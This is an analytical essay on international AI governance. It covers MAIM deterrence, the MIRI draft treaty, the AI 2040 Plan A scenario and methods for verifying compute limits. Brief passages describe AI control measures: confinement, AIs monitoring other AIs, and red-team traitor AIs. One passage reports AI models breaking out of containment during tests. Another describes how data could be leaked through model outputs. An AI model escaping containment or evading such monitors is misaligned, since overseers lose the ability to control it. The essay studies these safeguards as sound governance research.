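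In June 2025, Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's main nuclear sites, including Fordow, an enrichment plant inside a mountain. A preliminary American intelligence assessment put the delay to Iran's nuclear programme at a few months, while the Pentagon soon afterwards estimated one to two years. Iran suspended its cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors could then no longer verify where about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium was. That September, Hendrycks and Khoja compared MAIM to the "ongoing" American effort against Iran's programme. The comparison fits their argument that states will use preventive force, but it also suggests that states may have to keep using it.

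In all three cases the attackers did real damage, but none of the attacks made the target give up. After Osirak, Iraq tried harder and in secret, and after the 2025 strikes outsiders knew less about Iran's programme. These were also relatively easy cases, because neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons to retaliate with. A delay of a year or two might matter more in AI, where the leading countries may be only months apart, but that depends on somebody using the time to make the next attempt safer or prevent it.

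### Would anyone believe the threat?

*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), published by RAND, an American research organisation, is the best-known critique of MAIM. Mazarr restates its main points in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, and that it is hard to imagine intelligence good enough to justify starting a war. He warns that MAIM could lead to a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

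The victim could also threaten to retaliate. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney cite a 2018 American policy document declaring that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war.

MAD avoids some of these problems because it relies on retaliation. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) sets out the difference in a formal model. In a nuclear standoff, a first strike succeeds with probability *π* and brings a prize *V*. If it fails, the attacker suffers damage *D*, and the attempt costs *I* either way. Striking is better than waiting only if *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I* > 0, so the prize has to exceed (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*)/*π*. With *D* at 100 and *I* at 1, a strike with even odds needs a prize above 102, and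 one with a 10% chance of success needs a prize above 910. The expected damage from retaliation is what deters a strike. In the model's AGI race, a state that waits doesn't make a catastrophe any less likely, because its rival carries on, so the size of the catastrophe has no effect on the decision to race.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM depends on preemption, not retaliation. Reliable sabotage would change the model's result, since a state that held back could also stop its rival. But if superintelligence were worth 100 times the cost of the project, a government that cared only about average gains would go ahead unless sabotage had at least a 99% chance of stopping it. If a successful saboteur also inflicted a punishment as large as the prize, a chance of about 50% would be enough. For this reason, Abecassis expects MAIM would have to rely on threats against much more than AI projects,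 which would make it far more dangerous.

Real governments may be more cautious than this calculation assumes. Abecassis accepts that a high chance of losing a huge investment, or of starting a war, could deter leaders who dislike risk. Rehman and colleagues object that a state that halts its project to avoid sabotage loses the project anyway. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even against a state determined to race. The threat of sabotage could steer that state towards less dangerous methods and force it to divert money from research to protection. If it ignored repeated warnings, other states would also learn how hostile its intentions were.

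Models and exercises suggest that states might well carry out sabotage without deterring anyone. In the simplest model of the race in RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, mutual cooperation produces the most growth, but the United States and China both choose sabotage. Abecassis reports that players representing the two countries commonly sabotage each other in tabletop exercises. This slows both sides, but Abecassis had not yet seen it halt development. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes another game in which governments that thought they were falling behind sometimes turned to military action against the frontrunner. Players risk nothing by attacking, so such games are weak evidence about what real leaders would do.

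Much would depend on whether those leaders believed AGI would give a first-mover advantage. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND exercises in which participants who expected this advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. Leaders who doubted the advantage would have little reason to risk a war over it.

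### Would projects go into hiding?

A state that fears sabotage can spread its chips over many sites, defend them better or hide them. Some critics of MAIM recommend this. Mazarr wants the United States to disperse and protect its AI industry, and to exchange pledges with China not to attack each other's projects. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also want to make the industry resilient enough to discourage conflict. They draw on the Cold War, when both sides became safer once neither could disarm the other with a surprise attack.

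These proposals would weaken the conditions that MAIM needs, since a dispersed and hidden project is harder to detect and attack. Mazarr accepts this because he expects superintelligence to emerge gradually and unevenly, with no single moment when one country gains total power. If he is right, a surprise attack is a greater danger than a rival's breakthrough. But resilience doesn't stop a reckless developer, and if rivals can't disable a data centre, they can't shut it down even if its AI escapes control.

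A defender of MAIM, commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's article, suggested that a state could threaten to attack any large underground data centre while it was being built. The commenter conceded that poor visibility and unreliable attacks make MAIM less stable than MAD. States would eventually have to deal with both problems, perhaps by agreeing to keep their chips in a few exposed places. Few states would do that without assurances about when others would attack.

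### Would the standoff end the danger?

MAIM would leave every major power with the chips, the researchers and the motive to build superintelligence. It would work only against projects that rivals could find and damage, and cheaper training would shrink their share of all projects. Hendrycks and Khoja hope it will hold "for some years", until states can move to arrangements they can verify. MAIM therefore falls short of a pivotal outcome, because it is an unstable standoff that might buy time.

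Threatening sabotage might also reduce the goodwill that a lasting arrangement needs. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and urge the United States not to provoke a race. Repeated threats against Chinese data centres could provoke one. Hendrycks and Khoja, however, see the threats as a way towards cooperation, because a wary state will accept limits only if it can detect and stop cheating.

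Abecassis would set the red lines much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. A rival could then see a breach long before a superintelligence existed, and would have more time to respond with something milder than an attack. This would delay some of the benefits of advanced AI. Both sides would also have to agree on a limit on chips, so the threat of sabotage would help to enforce an agreement instead of replacing one.

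## What would a joint agreement on AI chips contain?

Two groups have designed agreements between the United States and China in enough detail for others to check. MIRI's governance team published its draft treaty in November 2025, and the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that writes AI scenarios, published *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026. Each design would put almost every AI chip where both governments can watch it. Under the MIRI draft, the governments would then stop AI from becoming more capable until researchers know how to make a superintelligence safe. Under Plan A, they would let AI become more capable in controlled steps and use the resulting AI for much of that research.

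### A council of two and a cap on training

Scher and colleagues place their agreement under an Executive Council with two founding members, the United States and China. A technical body runs the inspections and updates the limits. The council acts only by consensus, and either member can veto any of the technical body's decisions. In an emergency, the head of the technical body can change a limit at once, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it. Other countries can join the agreement, and the council may offer some of them a seat. Countries without a seat can only recommend amendments, which the council may ignore.

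The core of the draft is a set of compute thresholds:

- Below 10^22 FLOP, anyone may train a model without asking.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer must first submit its code, its data and an estimate of the run's size. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve in writing, and the developer may use only methods on an approved list.
- Above 10^24 FLOP, nobody may train a model, though the technical body can make exceptions for uses it considers safe, such as self-driving cars or medical technology.

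A run of 10^24 FLOP could train a model with 100 billion parameters on about 1.7 trillion fragments of text. This cap is deliberately lower than the amount of compute leading developers were already using. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025, took three times as much compute to train. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is a precedent for a cap below the current maximum, since it made the naval powers scrap dozens of large warships.

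By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP. Many are open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and no treaty could recall them. The draft therefore lets people keep using existing models but limits further training of them to 10^23 FLOP.

Within 120 days, each country would have to move every group of more than 16 H100-equivalents into a monitored facility. Owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely. Inspectors would follow each new chip from the factory to its data centre, and a factory where they couldn't do this would have to stop making AI chips. The council could also cap yearly production to prevent members from stockpiling chips before leaving the agreement. Sales of chips to countries outside the agreement would normally be forbidden. Even between members, sales of chipmaking equipment would need the council's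 consent, because a country might join, build a chip industry and then withdraw. A ban on research into more efficient training would keep the thresholds effective.

Enforcement starts with trade restrictions, sanctions and visa bans. If these fail or there is no time for them, any member may take what the draft calls Protective Actions against another member or an outsider. These include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes on data centres. The attacker has to state publicly what it is attacking and what would make it stop, and may not annex territory or try to change the target's government. The other members promise not to retaliate. This gives the threat of sabotage the early red lines that Abecassis, who co-wrote the draft, found missing from MAIM. The council reviews each attack afterwards, but it needs consensus, so the United States or China could presumably block a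 finding against itself.

Scher and colleagues don't think governments have the political will to sign such a treaty yet. They outline a gradual route to it. The two countries would first make joint declarations and exchange information about their data centres. They would then notify each other of large training runs and test ways to check how chips are used, and only after that accept binding limits.

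### What the limits mean in days

An H100 working at half its peak speed on 16-bit numbers does about 5 × 10^14 FLOP a second. A training run of *F* FLOP on *N* such chips takes *F* / (*N* × 5 × 10^14) seconds, if the chips work together without further losses.

| Chips | 10^22 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 weeks | 4 years | 400 years |
| 1,000 | 6 hours | 3 weeks | 6 years |
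| 100,000 | 3 minutes | under 6 hours | 3 weeks |

Scher and colleagues give shorter times for 16 chips (7.3 days and two years) because they assume 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes twice as fast.

On either assumption, the owner of 16 chips could secretly pass the 10^22 threshold within a couple of weeks, so at that scale the rule depends largely on voluntary compliance. The 10^24 cap is much harder to break with so few chips. The run would take years and could produce a model already behind the best ones of 2025. The limit on further training of existing models is weaker. Sixteen chips could do 10^23 FLOP of further training in less than five months, or about ten weeks with 8-bit numbers, and the owner could start from a powerful model that anyone can download. Scher and colleagues allow that the limit of 16 chips might have to fall to 8, which would double all these times. But they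 also think that, while intelligence services can probably locate data centres with around 10,000 H100-equivalents, finding clusters with fewer than 100 could be quite difficult.

A monitored facility with 100,000 chips could exceed the cap in an afternoon, so inspectors would have to notice a forbidden run within hours or make such a run physically difficult. One way to make it difficult is to connect the chips with cables that are fast enough to run a finished model but too slow to train a large one. If a government threw the inspectors out, the other parties would have only about three weeks to respond before it could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP there, though such a run might not be enough to produce AGI.

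The agreement would require a government that wants to leave to give twelve months' notice, and to hand over or disable its large clusters and chipmaking equipment before leaving. A country that had lost patience with the inspections might comply, but one that meant to race for superintelligence would have little reason to give notice.

### A ceiling that rises

Plan A is a year-by-year story with more than a dozen supplements on how the arrangements would work. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the story assumes that the American government makes only good decisions, but that everyone else behaves as they plausibly would, which includes cheating when that benefits them. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, contributed to the plan and defends it, but also points out weaknesses.

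In the story, the two governments reach a deal in 2029, when AI is close to designing its own successors. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, each country declares its computing infrastructure, and the whole world stops training new models while negotiations continue. The governments take joint control of the supply of new chips and move existing ones into data centres that both can audit. Eventually each chip also runs software that lets either government halt it. If the software isn't ready, the governments use cruder switches.

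The AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could find 98.5% of existing chips. China had roughly two million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so the remaining 1.5% would be 30,000, enough to complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in less than a day and one of 10^26 in about eleven weeks. By 2029 the hidden share would probably be much larger. Yet the team calculates that a covert project using these chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, which is plausible only because rivals would openly be running far more chips and better AI. *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges that the team's members had different intuitions about covert projects and still have "substantial uncertainty".

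From the early 2030s, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek resume training new models, inside the audited data centres. The two governments set a ceiling on how capable these models can be, and raise it for both countries at the same time. Everyone can use the results. The companies must also publish their research, a policy the plan calls total research transparency. The appeal, according to Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice*, is that people could learn which work is dangerous and stop doing it.

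However, companies may not release new open-weight models after 2030. Astral Codex Ten explains that nobody can add safeguards to a model once people have downloaded it. Publishing the research is meant to make up for this ban, because any company with as much computing power could then build a comparable model. The plan forecasts that this will leave about ten companies, in three to six countries, with at least a quarter of the leading company's computing power by 2035.

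In 2035 the governments stop raising the ceiling, with AI at about the level of the best human experts. Very large numbers of these AIs then work on alignment, among many other things. The plan doesn't assume they are trustworthy, because it relies mainly on control, which means keeping AIs where they couldn't escape even if they tried. The data centres' connections are so slow that copying a model out would take decades. AIs from other companies and countries watch everything the models do and report anything suspicious to people, while human experts and AIs playing the part of traitors keep testing the defences. These measures wouldn't contain a superintelligence, so the governments let nobody build one until about 2040, when the researchers are confident that their AIs are aligned.

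### How long to wait, and for what

| | MIRI draft | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted ability | Roughly that of 2025 models, plus safe specialised AI | Rises to the level of top experts by 2035 |
| Research on better AI | Restricted | Published |
| Duration | Unlimited | About eleven years, from 2029 to 2040 |
| Who works on alignment | Mainly people | Mainly expert-level AIs |
| What ends the halt | Proven methods and the council's consent | Confidence that the AIs are aligned |

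The AI Futures Project chose a decade because it expects any agreement to break down eventually. Alexander points to the START treaties, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for a few decades but had expired by 2026, and to the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which by his count lasted barely two years. A longer wait also gives a covert project more time and lets cheaper training weaken the limits. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the researchers believe people can delay superintelligence but can't prevent it.

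Scher and colleagues agree that their treaty might fail. But they think a five-year pause, for example, might be too short, because nobody knows how hard alignment is. Under a treaty of unlimited duration, governments can still lift the halt if alignment work goes well.

Suppose that an agreement has a 5% chance of collapsing each year. It has a 60% chance of lasting ten years and a 21% chance of lasting thirty. Suppose also that collapse always means disaster, and that a thirty-year halt is certain to be long enough if it lasts. The thirty-year halt is then the better choice only if a ten-year plan that runs its course has less than about a 36% chance of ending well. If thirty years might not be enough, that threshold is lower. This calculation somewhat understates the case for the longer halt, because researchers might have solved much of the problem by the time it collapsed. Still, anyone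 who prefers the longer halt must believe either that agreements can be made much less likely to collapse than this, or that a decade of work by expert-level AIs will probably go wrong.

MIRI's team believes the latter, and has called automating alignment research an irresponsible gamble. To address this risk, Plan A would keep the AIs securely confined. As Yudkowsky noted, AI models have already broken out of containment during tests, though those tests were much less heavily guarded than Plan A's data centres would be. The plan's schedule is also more tentative than its detail suggests. *AI 2040* sketches several alternatives, which Timewell lists as sabotaging China (Plan B), spending some of America's lead on safety (Plan C), racing at full speed (Plan D) and halting indefinitely (Plan S). In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one of the plan's authors wrote that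 Plan S "might even be better than Plan A".

Another participant there preferred a middle course, in which governments would tightly restrict the supply of computing power but let research on algorithms continue. The participant thought this could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. This approach would avoid the MIRI draft's limits on what researchers may study, but it would use up the safety margin those limits are meant to preserve.

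The designs also differ in what happens if the two governments disagree about when to restart. Under the MIRI draft, both must consent to lifting the cap, so a deadlock prolongs the halt. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A has no decision procedures and is therefore only half a deal. Plan A describes in detail how each government would monitor the other's chips. But if China wanted to raise the ceiling in 2033 and the United States didn't, they would need a rule for settling the matter, and the power to halt each other's chips would be a dangerous substitute for one.

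### A world dictatorship in other words?

In the comments on *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Yudkowsky wrote that Critch's AI immune system would need a "world global dictatorship" to run it. He asked who would control its weapons and whether it would stay friendly to its citizens. The draft from MIRI, Yudkowsky's own institute, would put the United States and China in charge, and a country that refused could face sanctions and eventually air strikes.

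Between the United States and China, the agreement is a pivotal process rather than a "dictatorship", because each could refuse to sign and would have a veto afterwards. For everyone else, it is closer to a pivotal act by two powers. India or Brazil could stay out, but would then have no right to large clusters of AI chips and could still be attacked for assembling them. If either joined, it would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors to train a medium-sized model at home. Plan A gives other countries data centres, access to the AIs and a share of the wealth they produce, but Alexander calls these countries "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers".

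Alexander answers the charge of dictatorship by comparing Plan A's chip rules to the way the United States regulates controlled medicines such as Xanax and Adderall. Manufacturers and pharmacies have to register and accept inspections, and pharmacies record each sale in a database that doctors can check. Patients and doctors find this annoying, but it hasn't produced a police state. Under Plan A, chip factories, their customers and data centres would also have to register and accept inspections. Alexander guesses that the chip business, now about as heavily regulated as the average American industry, would become more heavily regulated than 95% of American industries. He expects prices to rise by perhaps a few percent, in a market where the cost of a given amount of computing falls by 30% a year.

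The comparison works well for phones and laptops, which the plan would leave unrestricted at first. The plan estimates that training one frontier model would require linking 5–10% of all the world's phones and computers, which nobody could do in secret. If production of consumer devices were heading for twice its 2026 level, governments might have to cap it or require chips that can't train AI. At current growth rates, production would reach that level in the mid-2030s, though an economic boom driven by AI could bring the date forward.

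The comparison with drug regulation works less well for other parts of the designs. No country threatens to bomb another for making a drug without a licence. Drug regulators also don't usually restrict which ideas chemists discuss, whereas the MIRI draft would forbid people to publish, teach or fund prohibited AI research. Officials would track where former AI researchers worked, and American and Chinese officials could interview them. Plan A would interfere much less with researchers, since it requires them to publish. But it would confine AI-driven industrial growth to special economic zones heavily monitored by all the parties, which goes well beyond inspecting chip factories.

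Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement "creates some pathways for authoritarian risk". It would concentrate AI infrastructure in a few places, monitor training runs and track researchers, all of which a government could turn against its critics. To limit this risk, they suggest keeping officials' powers narrow, making their work transparent and having several countries share control. They mainly argue that the alternative is worse, because if a private company builds an aligned superintelligence first, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history and could make their rule permanent.

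That defence is strongest for readers who expect alignment to succeed. But Scher and colleagues think superintelligence built soon would probably escape everyone's control. If so, the agreement's risk of tyranny has to be weighed against extinction instead of a worse tyranny. Someone who thinks extinction and a worse tyranny are both unlikely would have little reason to accept the inspectors or the air strikes.

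Plan A aims to reduce concentrated power directly, by spreading computing power and knowledge among many companies. Alexander is less confident that this would work. He notes that a less idealistic government could adopt the ban on open-weight models, which concentrates power, and leave out the duty to publish research, which spreads it.

Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, raises the same kind of worry about each signatory. In China, AI could give the Party-state more power over its own people, even if it never gave China power over the world. In the United States, private companies own the laboratories and data centres, Congress controls the money and courts decide constitutional claims, so a president could not impose the deal alone. These checks would make Plan A slower to adopt but harder to abuse, and a president who bypassed them to save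 time would create the danger the plan is meant to avoid. One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement thought the government would be more likely to take over the AI companies, which would give it control of both the chips and the models.

The largest transfer of power in Plan A comes around 2040, after the chip rules have served their purpose. Once people are very certain that the AIs are aligned, governments give them the final say over matters such as the use of nuclear weapons. Presidents and party leaders continue to make policy, but if one of them tried to stage a coup or launch missiles without cause, the AIs would refuse. Alexander argues that by then the remaining dangers, including war and broken agreements, would come from people. The transfer would protect the world from dictators if the researchers were right about alignment, but if they were wrong, people might have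 no way to take the power back.

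## Could inspectors verify that everyone complies?

The United States and China are unlikely to limit their own AI while each suspects the other of continuing in secret. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) argues that verification could make each country more confident that the other is keeping its commitments, and so make a wider range of agreements possible.

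Koopmanschap and Barten divide the work into three tasks: keeping monitored chips from misuse, bringing all new chips under monitoring, and finding hidden existing chips. A government that wants to cheat needs to defeat inspectors at only one of these tasks, and would presumably choose the easiest. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, therefore treat a verification system as roughly as strong as its weakest part. If inspectors would catch 99% of forbidden training runs in monitored data centres but only 40% of those in hidden ones, a careful cheater would use a hidden data centre and have a 60% chance of getting away with it.

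### Keeping monitored chips from misuse

As a last resort, inspectors can switch the chips off. Koopmanschap and Barten regard this as reliable because the chips would all be in known buildings, where an operator can cut the power to every chip from one place. But governments want to keep using AI, so inspectors need a way to tell permitted work from forbidden training. The best evidence is the operator's code, data and model parameters, but these are also what the operator most wants to keep from a rival, and an inspector who could copy the parameters would have the whole model.

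Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, describe a way round this. The operator commits to a record of what its chips did, and later reveals parts of the record inside a neutral data centre that both governments have built and secured together. The commitment takes the form of hashes. A hash is a short string of characters that software computes from a piece of data. In practice, any change to the data produces a different hash, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to the data. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a MIRI working paper, follows much the same plan. The check would go roughly as follows:

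1. The operator declares what work its chips did, including the code, model and data they used.
2. A device on the data centre's connections computes hashes of everything that enters or leaves. The inspectors receive the hashes, while the operator keeps the data.
3. Later, the inspectors pick some of the hashes at random and ask for the data behind them.
4. The operator loads that data into the neutral data centre. Computers there hash it again to confirm that it is the original, then re-run the declared work to see whether they get the same results.
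5. The computers also test whether the work obeyed the rules. Only a short answer, such as "pass" or "fail", leaves the building.

Inspectors can re-run a random sample of records instead of all of them. If an operator had falsified one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks would give inspectors a 96% chance (1 − 0.999^3,200) of catching the operator, however many records there were.

Whichever side made the hashing device, the other would suspect it of tampering. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a gateway in which neither side has to trust the other's processors. The inspectors compute the hashes on their own processor. A passive optical splitter, which divides a beam of light in two, gives the operator a copy of everything sent to the inspectors, so the operator can confirm that they receive only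 hashes. To stop the operator from hiding messages in the timing or technical labels of the traffic, the gateway releases data on a fixed schedule and overwrites the spare fields with random numbers that the two sides generate together, so neither can choose them.

The largest remaining gap is in the AI's answers. Language models choose their words partly at random, and re-runs can differ slightly from the original, so the answers could carry some hidden information. In the worst case that Cankaya and colleagues consider, a data centre with 200,000 chips could leak a terabyte, enough for a large model, in less than three days. Making the computation exactly repeatable would close much of this gap, and DeepSeek has released software that does so. The gateway also covers only the boundary of the data centre. It makes a secretly trained model harder to take out, but doesn't stop anyone from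 training one inside.

Inspectors would therefore need other measurements to show that the chips had no time for undeclared work. Baker and colleagues suggest comparing the power the chips drew with the power the declared work should have needed. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tests a related method on a single Nvidia H200 chip. Kimpson clamped a sensor to the chip's power supply and recorded the current for 23.4 hours. A program learned what the current looked like when the chip was idle or answering requests, and raised an alarm at anything else. Although the program had been given no examples of training, it detected all 188 training episodes that Kimpson had mixed in with permitted work. The median delay was three seconds, and there was one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

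This is a strong result, but it comes from one chip running a very small model. If every chip in a data centre with 100,000 chips raised false alarms at the same rate, inspectors would receive about 270,000 a day. They would have to look for alarms on many chips at once, which a large training run should cause. The method also depends on a recording that contains only permitted work. When Kimpson added some training to the recording, the program could miss hidden training while appearing to work normally. Kimpson did not test the program against an operator who had studied it and adapted.

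AI chips could instead keep signed records of their own work, using security features inside the chip. This would give the clearest view of that work, but Baker and colleagues doubt that existing features could withstand a determined government. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's versions of these features in 2024. Manufacturers usually can't fix a hardware flaw after making the chip, and replacing four million H100s would cost about $120 billion. These problems are a strong reason to use separate devices that inspectors can add to existing data centres.

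Most of these devices are still proposals. Cankaya and colleagues have simulated their gateway in software at about 39 million bits a second, whereas a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 billion. Other engineers have built hardware that cleans up traffic at that speed, but nobody has demonstrated the complete gateway. The neutral data centre is also only a plan, though the UK AI Security Institute has run a pilot with Anthropic that used chips' security features for confidential safety tests. Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle at the boundary, since Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that measuring traffic there would add less than 0.01% to the upfront cost of a data centre. Measuring the much heavier traffic between chips inside the data centre would be harder.

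### Bringing new chips under monitoring

New chips are easier to control because so few factories make them. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, count fewer than 20 facilities that fabricate the most advanced AI chips, so inspectors could record each chip before it leaves. Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors then check random samples of chips until the end of the chips' lives, when the owners would destroy them. Cameras, hard-to-copy identification marks and location checks based on signal timing would help.

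Koopmanschap and Barten think that tracking new chips, and halting production wherever inspectors can't track them, would be technically sufficient today. A factory for frontier AI chips would be too large and complex to build secretly. If simpler chips became good enough, a secret factory would be easier to build, but it would still be larger and easier to find than the data centres it supplied.

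*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates physical inspection as ready to use, but notes that visits are labour-intensive and can't provide continuous monitoring. Avellar and Grunewald describe live video tours in which a remote auditor directs someone with a camera around the data centre. Such tours could save some journeys, but inspectors would still need to confirm that the camera was in the right building.

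Koopmanschap and Barten assume that each country enforces the rules properly at home, and don't examine the political problem of how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. If only Chinese officials recorded the chips leaving a Chinese factory, American officials would have little reason to trust their count.

### Finding hidden chips

Koopmanschap and Barten expect this to be the first of the three tasks to become impossible. They start from Epoch AI's figures, which cover about 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, it attributes about 1.1 million to China, and the rest belong to smaller companies or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these too, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. That gives a rough upper limit on the size of a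 hidden cluster.

Finding the chips is much harder. Epoch AI has located facilities that hold only 15% of them, or about three million. It used public sources and looked only for large sites, so governments with official declarations, inspectors and intelligence agencies should find far more. Plan A's figure of 98.5% depends on governments doing so. With a stock of 20.2 million chips, it would leave about 300,000 hidden, less than a third of the million that might remain unaccounted for.

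Satellite images reliably reveal data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. This limit comes from a single analysis, in which a program recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every one below. Intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller ones. But the smaller a data centre is, the more its cooling equipment and electricity use resemble those of an ordinary commercial building. There are also many more small data centres to check. Between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, according to an estimate that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, while 10,000 to 30,000 draw more than 0.1 megawatts. Millions of other businesses use about as much electricity as the smallest of these.

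How small a chip cluster inspectors must be able to find depends on how much computation is dangerous. The times below assume that each H100-equivalent runs at half its peak speed.

| Chips (H100-equivalents) | Power | How it looks from outside | Time for 10^24 FLOP | Time for 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Usually recognisable | 2 days | 8 months |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Hard to distinguish | 3 weeks | 6 years |
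| 100 | 0.1 MW | No distinctive signs | 8 months | 60 years |

If only runs of 10^26 FLOP or more are dangerous, satellites can find most of the facilities that matter, at least when nobody is trying to hide them. If 10^24 FLOP is enough to be dangerous, as the cap in the MIRI draft implies, a facility too small for satellites to recognise could complete a forbidden run in three weeks. Inspectors can still follow each monitored or new chip, however small the clusters become, because they already know those chips exist.

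Facilities of any size are harder to find when their operators try to hide them. Koopmanschap and Barten think it would be difficult to hide 100,000 H100-equivalents, but they can't rule out hidden facilities with 10,000 to 100,000. They stress that this range is very uncertain.

Scher and Thiergart would concentrate on tracking chips instead of hunting for secret data centres, because a missing chip is hard to tell from other computer equipment and several small sites may be able to work together on one training run. If inspectors account for every new chip, a cheater can use only the chips it hid before the agreement began. Inspectors would then be searching for a fixed stock, which would make up a shrinking share of the world's computing power as long as others kept making chips.

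Better monitoring of known data centres can't make up for a failure to find hidden ones. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a 2026 draft design for monitoring known data centres, doesn't cover undeclared ones, though its author calls them a very important problem and thinks the solutions are more political than technological. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight sets of proposals and found that they generally focused more on monitoring known facilities than on finding hidden ones or tracking new chips.

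### Whistleblowers, interviews and inconvenient evidence

People can reveal a data centre that satellites miss. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, and these lists probably leave out many of the people who built and maintained the data centres. If each person who knew about a covert project had an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be about 95% with 300 people but only 18% with 20. The real chances wouldn't be independent, since a government would choose loyal staff and watch them closely. AI that can do more of the engineering would also reduce the number of people who need to know.

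Governments could make reporting easier. Baker and colleagues suggest letting employees see some of what their employer has declared, so they can recognise a false statement. Employees could also meet inspectors regularly in person, which would make it harder for an employer to silence them. Anonymous channels and financial rewards might encourage more people to come forward.

Interviews could expose people who don't intend to reveal anything, because a group that is lying has to keep its stories consistent. Better lie detectors would make interviews more reliable, but Baker and colleagues don't recommend developing them, since governments could abuse the technology.

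Intelligence agencies can monitor a country without its cooperation. The International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of nuclear violations from national intelligence agencies. Smaller countries might have to rely on the United States and China to watch each other.

Officials may not act even on good evidence. One criticism of Plan A is that officials have to decide whether an anomaly is an accounting error or a sign of a covert project, and may explain away what they don't want to believe. Plan A's own appendix describes several hypothetical failures in which the monitoring works but people respond badly. For example, regulators defer to the companies they oversee, and leaders underestimate risks because they want their own projects to succeed.

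Defenders of Plan A can answer that it relies on incentives, because a government that cheats puts its own computing power at risk. That risk may deter deliberate cheating, but it won't necessarily stop an official from misreading ambiguous evidence. A rival government would be less inclined to excuse the same evidence, though it might make the opposite mistake and treat an accounting error as cheating.

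Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors respond to unclear findings in steps. Inspectors would first ask for an explanation, then investigate, then demand more intrusive checks in a limited area. After that, they could demand a temporary shutdown of the chips in question or impose partial penalties. Agreeing on these steps in advance would make an alarm harder to ignore and give governments options short of ending the agreement. Officials would still have to judge whether each explanation was good enough.

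### How long would the missing technology take?

Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that governments could not yet verify compliance with rules about what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort, and perhaps after only a few. They thought engineers could design, build and install some verification devices outside the chips within months. New security features inside the chips would take several years to spread, because factories would have to make enough new chips to replace much of the existing stock.

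Scher and Thiergart gave similar estimates in 2024. Governments could begin physical inspections immediately and set up a registry of chips in less than a year. In less than two years, engineers could probably design and test a secure processor to sit beside existing chips, but building sufficiently secure features into the chips themselves would take at least two. Most of the other methods they reviewed needed years of research. Baker and colleagues give no overall date, but expect that determined governments could evade the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress.

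These estimates assume a serious effort, but spending had hardly begun when the researchers made them. Baker and colleagues list $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one family of devices, and between $2 million and $10 million announced in 2025 for a wider range. Together, the two sums would buy no more than about 350 H100 chips at $40,000 each.

In 2026, Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* reported that researchers had mostly agreed on a minimum design, with devices outside the chips and a secure cluster for checking the records. Cankaya and colleagues expect a small team of engineers to need a few months to build a demonstration of their gateway.

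Mass production and testing would take longer. Baker and colleagues say that precise monitoring might need a sensor for every chip, or about 20 million sensors today. Security experts would have to try to defeat the equipment before rival governments could rely on it. Amodo says in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that developers of verification tools need governments and companies to decide which claims they most want to check, because some tools can check only one claim. Amodo is a hardware company that hosted the chip in Kimpson's experiment and is building verification tools.

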